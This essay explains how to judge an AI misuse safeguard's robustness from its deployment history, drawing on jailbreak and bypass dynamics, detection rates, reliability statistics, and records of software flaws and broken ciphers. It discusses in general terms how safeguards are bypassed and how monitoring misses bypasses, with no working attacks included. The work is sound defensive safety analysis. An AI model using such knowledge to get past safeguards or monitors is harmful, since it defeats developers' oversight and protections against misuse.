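# How the past deployment history of an AI safeguard bears on its expected robustness

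## What a deployment history records and the two ways to read it

An AI safeguard is a technical or procedural measure meant to stop people from getting harmful help from an AI system, such as help with making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers reuse safeguards from one model to the next, so outsiders may have spent months trying to defeat a new model's safeguards before the model is ready. A safeguard's deployment history is the record of that earlier use. It includes the safeguard's versions, the attacks it faced, the ways people found to get past it, who learned of those ways, and what the developer fixed.

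A developer deciding whether to rely on the safeguard again has to use this record to estimate its robustness, meaning how much effort and skill it takes to defeat the safeguard. A long history under attack can suggest that the safeguard is strong, or that attackers have already had a long time to work out how to defeat it.

### Safeguards, bypasses and robustness

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, drew up a set of safeguards that they expected leading AI companies to use. The developer trains the model to refuse requests that could help someone cause large-scale harm (refusal training). It also uses classifiers, separate models that block requests or answers they classify as harmful. One checks each request on arrival, another checks the request and answer together, and both log what they block. The developer suspends users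 who keep sending suspicious requests, then warns and bans them, and uses identity checks to make it hard for them to return under a new name. It also pays for reports of ways around these safeguards and uses them to update the model and classifiers every 24 hours.

Monitoring adds a slower check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that developers can use stored logs to find patterns that live detection missed. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), distinguishes robustness claims from monitoring claims. A robustness claim is that malicious users cannot get dangerous help, while a monitoring claim is that the company stops them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. A deployment history can support either claim without supporting the other.

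The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by purpose. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, prevent users from getting harmful behaviour out of a system. Access safeguards keep dangerous users off it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective over time. Maintenance safeguards affect how a deployment history should be read. If a classifier held up for a year while its developer retrained it daily, the record reflects both the classifier and the retraining, so it is a poor guide to how the classifier would do without retraining.

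A bypass, or jailbreak, is an input or method that makes an AI system give help its safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers engage a red team to attack the system and report bypasses before others find them. A red team is most informative when its members work as adaptive attackers, who study the particular defence and change their methods to defeat it.

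Clymer and colleagues measure robustness by plotting the time a red-team member has spent evading the safeguards against the number of harmful requests that got through. E(r) is the total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards, and Q is the number of requests a day that a would-be criminal could usefully put to an unprotected model. In this framework, safeguards only add delay, so a project that needs r requests takes r/Q days without them and r/Q + E(r) days with them.

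With a universal jailbreak, an attacker may spend weeks getting the first request through and almost no effort on the next hundred. Somebody who picks up the finished method from a forum needs little effort even for the first. E(r) therefore depends on attacker familiarity, which is how much potential attackers already know about a safeguard and what defeats it, so robustness can fall sharply even if the safeguard doesn't change.

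### Two readings of the same record

Cryptographers have long treated survival under attack as the best evidence of a cipher's strength. Bruce Schneier observed in *Schneier's Law* that anyone can create a cipher he himself can't break, but that it is hard to create one nobody else can break. He saw no way to demonstrate that strength except through years of analysis by the best cryptographers.

Software engineers have their own version, the "test of time", which holds that a component with a long record is a good candidate for reuse. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) traced this view to the standard models of how people discover flaws. In these models, users and attackers find the easy flaws soon after release, the maker fixes them, and the remaining flaws take more and more work to find.

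Clark and colleagues laid out this reasoning in order to dispute it. In their data on popular software, the time from a product's release to its first publicly known flaw, which they called the honeymoon period, tended to be longer than the time between the first flaw and the second, even though all the easiest flaws were still there at the start. They attributed this to attackers' growing familiarity with the software. In *Blood in the Water*, Clark, Blaze and Smith wrote that as the first flaws come to light, attackers gain expertise and find further flaws more efficiently, even after the maker has patched the easy ones.

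Something similar could easily happen with AI. As Clymer and colleagues point out, release exposes a safeguard to far more people than any red team includes. Many of them mean no harm but share what they find, and a hobbyist's discovery makes the safeguard easier to bypass for everyone who reads about it.

Both readings can be true of a single safeguard. A repair removes a weakness, but the bypass that prompted it shows people what sort of weakness to look for. Which effect is larger depends largely on how many weaknesses there were at the start. Several rounds of attack and repair leave little to find if there were few, but if the supply is practically endless, removing three of them changes almost nothing, and the attackers keep what they learned. There is some reason to fear that AI safeguards are closer to the second case, because the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for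 Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline, describes them as often underdeveloped and brittle. The cryptographers' argument also depends on everybody having spent those years attacking the same cipher, whereas AI developers keep changing the system under attack.

### What "it has been deployed before" runs together

Attack effort is the number of hours of skilled work that attackers or testers have spent against a safeguard. It depends little on how long the safeguard has been deployed. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier (1999) describes a client who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke it in a day. The client fixed it, and the firm broke the second version in two days and then broke the third. The firm failed to break the fourth in the 40 hours that the contract specified, and the client was satisfied.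 Schneier thought the client was worse off in a way, because the cipher was no longer obviously flawed and he now had a written analysis to show buyers.

Yet Schneier credited the cycle of breaking and fixing with producing most good cryptographic systems. The client's 40 hours of analysis were too few compared with the hundreds of thousands that Schneier attributed to DES, a widely used cipher, and its successor triple-DES. How much confidence a given number of hours without a successful attack justifies is a statistical question, and a release date alone is not enough to answer it.

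The number of bypasses found is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the detection rate, the share of successful bypasses that the developer notices. Three known bypasses suggest about one missed if the rate is 75%, and about 27 missed if it is 10%. People also disagree about what counts as a bypass, so two honest record-keepers could log the same episode differently. For example, Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that when a researcher presented evidence of a bypass of Claude Fable 5, its developer, Anthropic, replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

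Who knows about a jailbreak also matters. Anthropic has published a draft framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks. Its first criterion is discoverability, meaning who reported the technique, how they found it and how well known it is, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026) on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal. Other criteria cover how easily someone could turn the technique into a tool and how much it unlocks. Public knowledge of a jailbreak doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested leading models against jailbreaks that were already widely accessible, and multiple models fell short of the minimal standard it proposed for resisting them.

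Repairs differ in how many attacks they cover. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that when Anthropic returned Fable 5 to service in mid-2026, a new classifier blocked, in over 99% of cases, the technique that had caused the trouble. That result is much weaker evidence about how the safeguard will handle the next technique. The Frontier Model Forum regards training against known jailbreaks as a baseline defence that can turn into a game of cat and mouse and may fail against novel attacks. Developers who patch a model too eagerly also make it decline legitimate requests, such as medical questions. If they later loosen the filter to win back users, they may reopen part of the vulnerability, so a list of repairs should include whether each is still in force.

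Finally, the safeguard in use today may differ from the one in the deployment record, even if the product name is the same. The Frontier Model Forum says developers generally need to retrain linear probes, which are classifiers that check a model's internal computations, for each new model version. Further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples can also undo a model's refusal training.

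Outsiders rarely see a safeguard's full deployment history. AI developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Those best able to judge the history are usually the ones who want to reuse the safeguard.

### An old filter and a new one

Suppose a developer must choose between two filters for its next model. The old filter has been in use for two years. Attackers found three bypasses in that time, and the developer fixed all three. The new filter is a month old and has no recorded bypasses because nobody has attacked it.

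Nobody has attacked the new filter yet, so its record of zero bypasses is no evidence of how robust it is. Comparing bypass counts would favour it over the other filter, which has three, so that can't be the right way to choose between them.

Suppose also that skilled testers have spent 3,000 hours on the old filter. All three bypasses turned up in the first 300 hours. The developer fixed the underlying weakness each time, and testers who then tried variations did not get through. No description of the bypasses became public, and the detection rate in test exercises was high. Given these facts, the old filter is a much safer choice.

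This history favors changing the safeguards. For 20 months, almost nobody tried to bypass the old filter. Then three bypasses appeared within ten weeks, with less time between each repair and the next bypass. All three exploited the same weakness, each repair blocked only the reported version, and detailed accounts are circulating online. The initial quiet period seems to be over, and a fourth bypass will probably appear soon.

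Even here the new filter isn't automatically the better choice. It has an advantage only if it works differently enough that the lessons circulating about the old filter don't carry over. If the developer built it on the same design and the same training examples, attackers already know a fair amount about it. It would be sensible to pay a red team to spend a few hundred hours on the new filter before choosing, and to give the team everything the public knows about the old one.

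### How robustness falls

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes safeguards as developing while the way AI systems are built, people's knowledge of how they work, and attackers' methods of misusing them all keep changing. Each of these changes can make a safeguard already in use less robust in a separate way.

A known attack can spread to people who would use it without anyone discovering anything new. Clymer and colleagues simulated an extreme version, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless and everyone knows it. With their example settings, risk crossed the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak appeared, because novices attempting large-scale harm may need months to carry it through. That delay leaves time for a developer who can repair the safeguard or restrict access within one month. The settings are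 illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues call the parameters highly uncertain. They also concede that a month would be too slow for a harm that takes only days to bring about.

Attackers can also get better at finding new bypasses. Fixing the known ones offers limited protection against this, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers leave a margin of safety at release, partly because threat actors may keep learning how to get around safeguards. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) gives some idea of how filters age without updates. The security company Sangfor kept updating a filter with 1.7 billion parameters as new threats emerged, and on six of those threats it came to outperform fixed filters with up to 9 billion parameters. The comparison favors the updated filter because Sangfor had adapted it to those threats, but a developer who freezes a filter at release accepts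 the same disadvantage.

The remaining danger is that the system around the safeguard changes, which can weaken the safeguard even if attackers learn nothing new. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) deals with AI systems that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Their interfaces change, developers update their extensions, and controls that were once adequate can become outdated without anyone noticing. A deployment history gives little warning of this because the attack effort it records was directed at the earlier system. If a developer keeps the old filter but gives the model behind it new tools and persistent memory, the history includes no attack effort against those additions.

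## What surviving attack proves: the statistics

Suppose nobody has bypassed a safeguard in 2,000 hours of skilled attack. The safeguard may be very strong, or the attackers may have been unlucky. How much we can conclude from this record depends on how the chance of a bypass changes as the attack goes on. The simplest assumption is that each hour has the same small chance of producing a bypass, regardless of what happened earlier. This is false because real attackers learn, but it gives exact answers and a baseline for working out how much each departure from it matters.

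### From clean hours to a bound

If bypasses occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). A long clean record is unlikely if λ is high, so it is evidence against high values of λ. Researchers usually rule out any λ that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Since e^(−λT) equals 0.05 when λT is about 3, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T per hour. Medical researchers use the same rule to bound the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

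After 2,000 hours without a bypass, the 95% upper bound on the bypass rate is 0.0015 per hour. A safeguard with that rate has a 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%, chance of at least one bypass in the next 500 hours. So 2,000 clean hours can't rule out, at that confidence level, a safeguard that is more likely than not to fail within the next 500.

That 53% is the worst case the record leaves open. A forecast has to average over all the possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did this for software that has run without failing. They started from a uniform prior, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible before testing. After T clean hours, the probability density for λ is T·e^(−λT). Multiplying this by e^(−λx), the chance of surviving x further hours at that rate, and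 integrating over λ gives a very simple result:

chance of surviving x further hours = T/(T + x)

After 2,000 clean hours, the safeguard has an 80% chance of surviving 500 more, a 50% chance of surviving 2,000 more, and about a 2% chance of surviving 100,000 more.

The last figure is the relevant one for mass deployment, since a product open to the public can attract ten thousand curious people who spend ten hours each, or 100,000 hours in total. Aircraft makers face the same gap between testing and use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) estimates perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification, against 100 million to a billion flights in service. By the formula above, after 1,000 test flights without a failure, the chance of flying 100 million more without one is about 1 in 100,000. The paper proposes requiring only enough confidence at the start to cover the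 first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and then using those months as evidence for the next six.

### Hours of effort

The T in these formulas has to count attack effort, not calendar time. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed measuring security by effort, which included attackers' money, skill and experience as well as their hours. Effort also includes practice on other systems, such as a month spent working on a similar model, so a developer's logs can leave out much of it.

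Measuring survival by attackers' effort separates two things that determine how long a safeguard lasts. The chance that a given amount of effort breaches it depends mostly on the safeguard itself, while the amount of effort attackers put in each month depends on who wants to defeat it. The same safeguard can therefore last a year on an obscure product and a week on a popular one.

If the rate is constant, only total effort matters, so a thousand people trying for an hour each count the same as one person trying for a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues called the assumptions behind this very naive. Some bypasses presumably take weeks of building on partial results, and no number of one-hour attempts would find them. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues later ran two experiments on how to measure effort and the attacker's reward (*Towards operational measures of computer security*, 1995),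 but there is still no way to convert casual hours into expert ones. Adding the two together makes a deployment history look stronger than it is.

### Bypasses that nobody noticed

A record can be clean because there were no bypasses or because the developer missed them. If the developer notices a share d of successful bypasses, noticed bypasses arrive at a rate of dλ. The clean record bounds dλ at 3/T, so it bounds λ at 3/(dT).

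With a detection rate d of 0.1, the upper bound after 2,000 hours is 0.015 bypasses per hour, ten times higher than with perfect detection. At that rate, a bypass within the next 500 hours is almost certain. The forecast formula T/(T + x) becomes dT/(dT + x), which lowers the chance of surviving 500 more hours from 80% to 29%. In effect, 2,000 hours of attack at a 10% detection rate provide as much evidence as 200 hours with perfect detection.

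Published reliability figures usually assume that d is 1. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a standard example. If a system handles 4,602 test demands without failing, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. The paper states that this holds only if the tests represent real use and the check that decides whether each one succeeded is perfect.

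The condition is easier to meet with a red team than with the public, because red-team members have every reason to report a bypass that a criminal would want to keep secret. An hour of red-team work can therefore provide as much evidence of robustness as several hours of public exposure, even if the attackers are equally skilled.

Littlewood and colleagues imagined an observer of a security test who sees every breach, including those the system's owner misses. An owner who learned how far his own count fell short could correct his view of how secure the system is in real use. Developers can approximate this by having testers bypass the safeguard and counting how many of those bypasses the monitoring catches. This measures d for the kinds of bypass the testers already know, but d is probably lower for new kinds, which matter most here.

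### What the assessor already believed

Littlewood and Strigini conceded that their uniform prior was rather unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. They therefore asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. One such prior already gave the system a 46% chance, so the test added only four percentage points.

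Littlewood and Strigini also considered a developer that bases its prior belief on its own past successes. If a method has worked n times out of n, and the observer started out ignorant, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four successful safeguards in a row, the fifth would have an 83% chance of success. Even this figure requires the fifth to be similar to the first four, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

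Assessors also find it hard to state a complete prior, and if they fill the gaps with a convenient curve, that choice can strongly affect the result. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking for only one or two beliefs and then assuming the worst prior consistent with them. In an example from Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands. Before any testing, the expert can safely claim only a failure rate of about 1 in 95, because the worst prior puts the remaining 1% of probability on a system that always fails. Fifty demands without a failure lower the claimed rate to about 1 in 1,750. Further testing hardly helps, because the claimed rate never falls below the original 1 in 2,000, however many demands the system handles without failing.

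To go further, the expert has to state another belief before the testing starts. It could be a probability that the failure rate is below some much smaller figure, but experts are very poor at judging such extremes. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues thought that experts would be more comfortable giving a probability that the system has no faults. That may be reasonable for a simple device that shuts down a reactor, but it is hard to justify for a classifier that has to judge anything a person might type. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) found that as the number of future demands rises, conservative confidence in surviving all of them falls towards the lowest supportable probability that the software has no faults, which is zero for a safeguard that nobody believes to be flawless.

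Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, used the same approach to decide how fast a fleet of self-driving vehicles could grow. After a period of accident-free operation, assessors can be 95% confident of the same amount again only if they started out 82% confident that the vehicles have no dangerous design faults. For five times as much operation they need to start at 92%, and for a hundred times at about 95%, which is nearly all the confidence they want to end up with.

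A record of safe operation also supports confidence over a shorter future period when deployment is growing. In their model, a year without failures covers the next five years if the fleet stays the same size, but only about a year and a half if new vehicles keep joining at a steady rate. The same arithmetic applies to an AI product that attracts more attackers each month, although the vehicles face no adversary.

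The argument for a safeguard may also be wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider a system whose assessors are 99% sure that it fails at most once in a billion demands. If they are wrong, it fails at most once in a thousand. The upper bound on the risk of failure per demand is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Arguing for an even smaller failure rate would barely lower this bound unless it also reduced the doubt.

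### What repairs add

Few safeguards in long use have a spotless record, so the calculation has to include the effect of repairs. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) applied a result from software reliability to security flaws. If attackers hit a flaw at a rate of E per hour, and the developer repairs every flaw as soon as someone finds it, the flaw is still there after t hours with probability e^(−Et). On average it therefore contributes E·e^(−Et) to the failure rate. Common flaws contribute little because somebody has probably found them already, and very rare ones because attackers seldom hit them. The largest contribution, about 0.37/t, comes from a flaw with E = 1/t, so a fixed number of flaws gives a total failure rate of at most a constant divided by t.

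Anderson wrote the failure rate after t hours of testing as K/t, where K depends on the system's initial quality. He reported that this holds approximately over a wide range of testing times. Halving the failure rate means doubling the total testing time, so a system needs roughly 100,000 hours of testing to run for 100,000 hours between failures.

Reliability can grow more slowly than testing time. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose makers repaired faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

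Anderson showed that, under the model's assumptions, publishing a system's design helps attackers and defenders equally. If secrecy makes flaws five times harder to find, attackers need five times as long to find each one, but the developer's testers have also removed fewer of them, and the two effects cancel. A developer gains from secrecy only if its own testers have better access than the attackers do, and Anderson thought outside effort would soon outweigh even this advantage. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that hides how its classifier works from its red team as well as from the public.

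His extreme case is less comforting. Suppose a system has a million flaws, each so rare that finding it takes a billion hours on average. An attacker needs only one flaw and can find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand flaws, so the chance that the defender has repaired the one the attacker uses is about 1 in 1,000. This example quantifies the worry that AI safeguards have a practically endless supply of weaknesses.

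Repairs can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini noted that most growth models assume perfect fixes, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards. A cautious assessor therefore counts clean hours from the last repair. The old filter had 3,000 hours of testing, with three bypasses in the first 300. Counting only the 2,700 hours since then, and assuming that testers would have noticed any bypass, gives it an 84% chance of surviving 500 more. If the repairs had achieved nothing, all 3,000 hours and all three bypasses would count, and the same method would give 54%. The timing favours the higher figure, because three bypasses arriving at a constant rate would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of all falling in the first tenth of the hours. But testers who tried their best ideas first and then ran out would produce a similar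 record.

### Attackers who learn, choose and share

Littlewood and colleagues recognized this problem in 1993. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so their success rate falls as effort accumulates, but they also learn from their failures, which raises it. The two effects might roughly cancel, and an owner who faces a succession of attackers, each making a small effort, might see a nearly constant rate. The researchers left this as an open question for experiments.

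It is easy to work out how much the answer matters. Suppose the rate falls in proportion to the square root of the effort spent so far. Averaging over the unknown scale of the rate, as before, turns T/(T + x) into its square root. If the rate instead rises in direct proportion to effort, the result is the square of T/(T + x). After 2,000 clean hours, the chance of no bypass is then:

| Further hours of attack | Rate falls | Rate constant | Rate rises |
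|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 89% | 80% | 64% |
| 2,000 | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 14% | 2% | 0.04% |

Changing this assumption changes the exact percentages, but all three columns still depend only on x/T, the ratio of future effort to past effort. The outlook for mass deployment also remains poor, although 14% is much better than 2%.

Attackers also choose what to attack and how. Anderson observed that software can look very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, then show several faults quickly when a second person takes over, because the first tester's later work partly repeated earlier tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) analysed an assessor who suspects that tests resemble one another. The confidence this assessor can conservatively claim rises at first with each clean test, but eventually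 peaks and falls towards zero, probably because a very long clean run starts to look like the same test repeated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that confidence does not fall this way if the system might be free of faults. Clean tests then never reduce confidence, though it levels off short of certainty.

Attackers can suddenly change targets for reasons that have nothing to do with the safeguard. When Sky-TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally and worked hard to break the encryption, as Anderson recounted in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*. Hours without a breach before such a change are little evidence of how the safeguard will fare against the people who arrive after it.

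The formulas fail worst when attackers share what they learn. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for some 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had paid them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, which by Anderson's account left the technology largely ineffective. Twenty years was the wrong value for T because so little of that time was spent on attacks, but a correct T wouldn't have predicted the later attacks either, because publication changed both the number of attackers and what each of them knew. The formulas cover only the time until the first bypass, so they can't predict what happens once a universal jailbreak is public.

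Most of these departures, including missed bypasses, repeated tests, learning and publication, make a clean record weaker evidence than T/(T + x) implies. The exceptions are attackers who run out of ideas, testers more capable than later attackers, and good independent reasons to trust the design. Without evidence of one of these, a developer should treat T/(T + x) as an optimistic forecast and not expect a safeguard to withstand many times the effort it has already faced.

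A change in the surrounding system also weakens the evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculated how much a self-driving vehicle's clean record in one setting supports its use in another, assuming the new setting is probably no more dangerous. With 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, conservative confidence was 84%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raised it to about 90%, by which point the gain was levelling off. Further scenarios in the new setting raised confidence more. For an AI safeguard moved to a model with new abilities, the assumption that the new setting is no more dangerous would itself need evidence.

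## The record of software and ciphers in use

A system may become easier to break as attackers learn about it, or harder as they run out of flaws to find. People have attacked the same programs and ciphers for decades and published much of what they found, so researchers can check which effect was larger.

### The honeymoon study

Clark and colleagues gathered release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, web browsers and servers. They matched these to public reports from 1999 to early 2008 of flaws with a demonstrated working attack. They counted a version as having a honeymoon if the time from its release to its first reported flaw was longer than the time from the first flaw to the second.

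By this measure, 431 versions, or 62%, had one. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, and the first wait was typically about one and a half times as long as the second. The standard models of flaw discovery predict that the first wait will be shorter than the second.

The effect is real but fairly modest. If people discovered flaws at a constant rate, half of the versions would have a honeymoon by chance. The share also varied by year, from 71% in 2002 to 49% in 2004. About a fifth of the first flaws were public before release, because the makers had shipped new versions without repairing old problems. Once Clark and colleagues allowed for these, the two waits were typically equal. Equal waits still count against the standard models, because they mean that repairing the first flaw did not delay the second.

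The main evidence that attackers' familiarity with the code was responsible came from reused code. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a new version also existed in an earlier one, where it had usually gone unreported. Such flaws can't have been very easy to find, or people would have found them sooner. Clark and colleagues concluded that attackers had studied the old code and applied what they learned to the new release.

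The 77% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the code in a new version is old. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found that new or altered code made up only 2% to 14% of each later release of the operating system OpenBSD. If the programs in the honeymoon study were similar, old code had fewer first flaws than its size would suggest. The timing is more persuasive, because the ratio of the first wait to the second was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code. Attackers apparently needed longer to get started on code they had never seen.

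Clark and colleagues suggested that finding one flaw could speed up the discovery of the next, because finders may look for similar flaws or reuse the tools they built, and news of the flaw may attract more attackers. The study can't separate the effect of more attackers from that of greater familiarity with the software, because it measured calendar days rather than hours spent attacking. A new release also has few users at first, so attackers have less reason to target it. Even though anyone can read their code, open-source releases had a somewhat longer median honeymoon than the others, at 115 days compared with 98.

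### Old code that became safer

OpenBSD's developers have long put security first. Ozment and Schechter followed the system through fifteen releases over seven and a half years, starting in May 1998. They traced each of 140 reported flaws through the source code to find out when it had entered. Of these, 87 were present at the start of the period, and the rest came with later changes.

Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. This is the strongest evidence in the software literature that age can improve security, but the change was slow. A statistical test showed signs of improvement after four years and reached significance only after six. Half of the reported original flaws took at least 2.6 years to surface. Only one of seven reliability-growth models fitted the data acceptably. By that model's estimate, 68% of the original flaws had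 been found by the end of the study, which leaves about 40 undiscovered.

Even these figures show a hint of a honeymoon. People found 16 of the original flaws in the first two releases (roughly the first year), 11 in the second year and 24 in the third. The numbers are small and noisy, but they fit a discovery rate that rises while people learn a product and falls once they have found much of what they can. That would reconcile the two studies, since one covers the first months after a release and the other found a clear decline only over six years. Few AI safeguards stay in use for six years in similar form, so many may never reach the stage at which OpenBSD improved.

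Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because it was a favourable case. Its developers had audited the code and repaired many flaws before the study began. The evidence was less favourable for ordinary software. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate over long periods, and he found no convincing decline in that rate for three of the four operating systems he examined.

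Neither study measured how hard people were looking for flaws. A fall in reports could mean that OpenBSD had fewer flaws left or that fewer people were searching for them, and Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they could not tell which from their data. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that for the browser maker Mozilla and the Tomcat web server, the number of people repairing flaws rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. More staff may find more flaws, or more flaws may require more staff, but in both cases the number of repairs partly reflects the number of people making them.

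In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became safer, although recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors, which suggests that the gain came largely from fixing existing code. The study counts flaws that people found later, and people have had less time to find those in recent releases, so these releases look safer than they are.

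Routine maintenance removes some flaws by accident, but unevenly. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (Lohn, 2018) estimated that developers would eventually change about 78% of the lines in Firefox's main programming language and leave the rest untouched. A flaw that has survived many revisions is therefore likely to survive the next one.

### Flaws that their finders kept secret

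Public reports leave out the flaws that people find and keep secret. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) gained rare access to a private group's collection of more than 200 exploits, or working attack programs, from 2002 to 2016. Each used a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw with no public fix when the group acquired the exploit.

These exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after their initial discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in the collection. A rediscovery rate means little without its time window, because the figure was under 1% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years.

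During this time, a program's public record could look clean while a private group had a working exploit. In the previous section's terms, the detection rate for these flaws was low. No characteristic of a flaw clearly predicted whether it would last, though the sample may have been too small to show one.

An average life of 6.9 years is compatible with a median honeymoon of 110 days, because the honeymoon ends when any flaw becomes public, while the RAND figure is about one particular flaw. If each flaw takes 6.9 years on average to become public, a release with 16 flaws has an even chance that at least one will do so within 110 days. Ablon and Bogart noted that low rediscovery could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find. The short honeymoons favour the first explanation, at least for popular software of that period. If so, repairing one publicly known flaw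 does little about the others that attackers may know of.

The 6.9-year figure may not apply to other collections. Exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Brown of Exodus, a company that supplied exploits to customers, put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

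Flaws that attackers already use may also be detected sooner. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) cites an earlier study of real attacks in which such flaws went undetected for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, exploitation increased nearly tenfold. Disclosure lets the maker repair a flaw, but many more attackers also learn about it.

### Three cipher histories

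Cryptographers can often measure how close an attack has come to breaking a cipher. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds, and the number of rounds they can break shows how much margin the full cipher has left.

AES became a US standard in 2001. The full cipher has withstood every significant attack since, including a substantial amount of unpublished testing by the National Security Agency, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Attacks on versions reduced to seven rounds have existed for more than a decade, but they are far from practical. One would require the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing.

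SHA-1, a 1995 standard for computing a short fingerprint of a file, became less secure in stages. It is secure only if nobody can produce two files with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair should take about 2^80 steps. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a way to do it in 2^69, still too many to carry out at the time. Researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, produced an actual pair in 2017, so people who relied on SHA-1 had twelve years to replace it after the 2005 result.

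SIKE was a method for exchanging keys, designed to resist quantum computers and based on a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo. In July 2022 the US standards body NIST kept it in its competition for new standards. At the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) cites SIKE as an example of a critical flaw found late in a standards process.

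Christophe Petit gave some warning in 2017 when he showed that altered versions of the scheme were weak, but no published attack had come close to the version in the competition. Castryck and Decru relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Specialists had studied SIKE for eleven years without connecting it to that theorem.

AES also had eleven years behind it in 2012, so age alone could not have distinguished it from SIKE. But many more people had attacked AES, and their progress against reduced versions directly measured its security margin. Cryptography Engineering adds a difference in design. Ciphers like AES are deliberately messy and hard to untangle, while public-key systems such as SIKE and RSA need a neat mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut for the key's owner. Too few people have studied these problems for anyone to be certain that no good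 attacks remain.

### A new kind of attacker

Almost all the attackers in these records were human, but by 2026 AI models were finding flaws that people had missed. HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had halved the scheme's effective key size in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38.

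The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed the scheme. But the researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Cryptography Engineering described it as a much more thorough application of tools everyone in the field already had. Reviewers had evidently left many known methods untried in two years of review.

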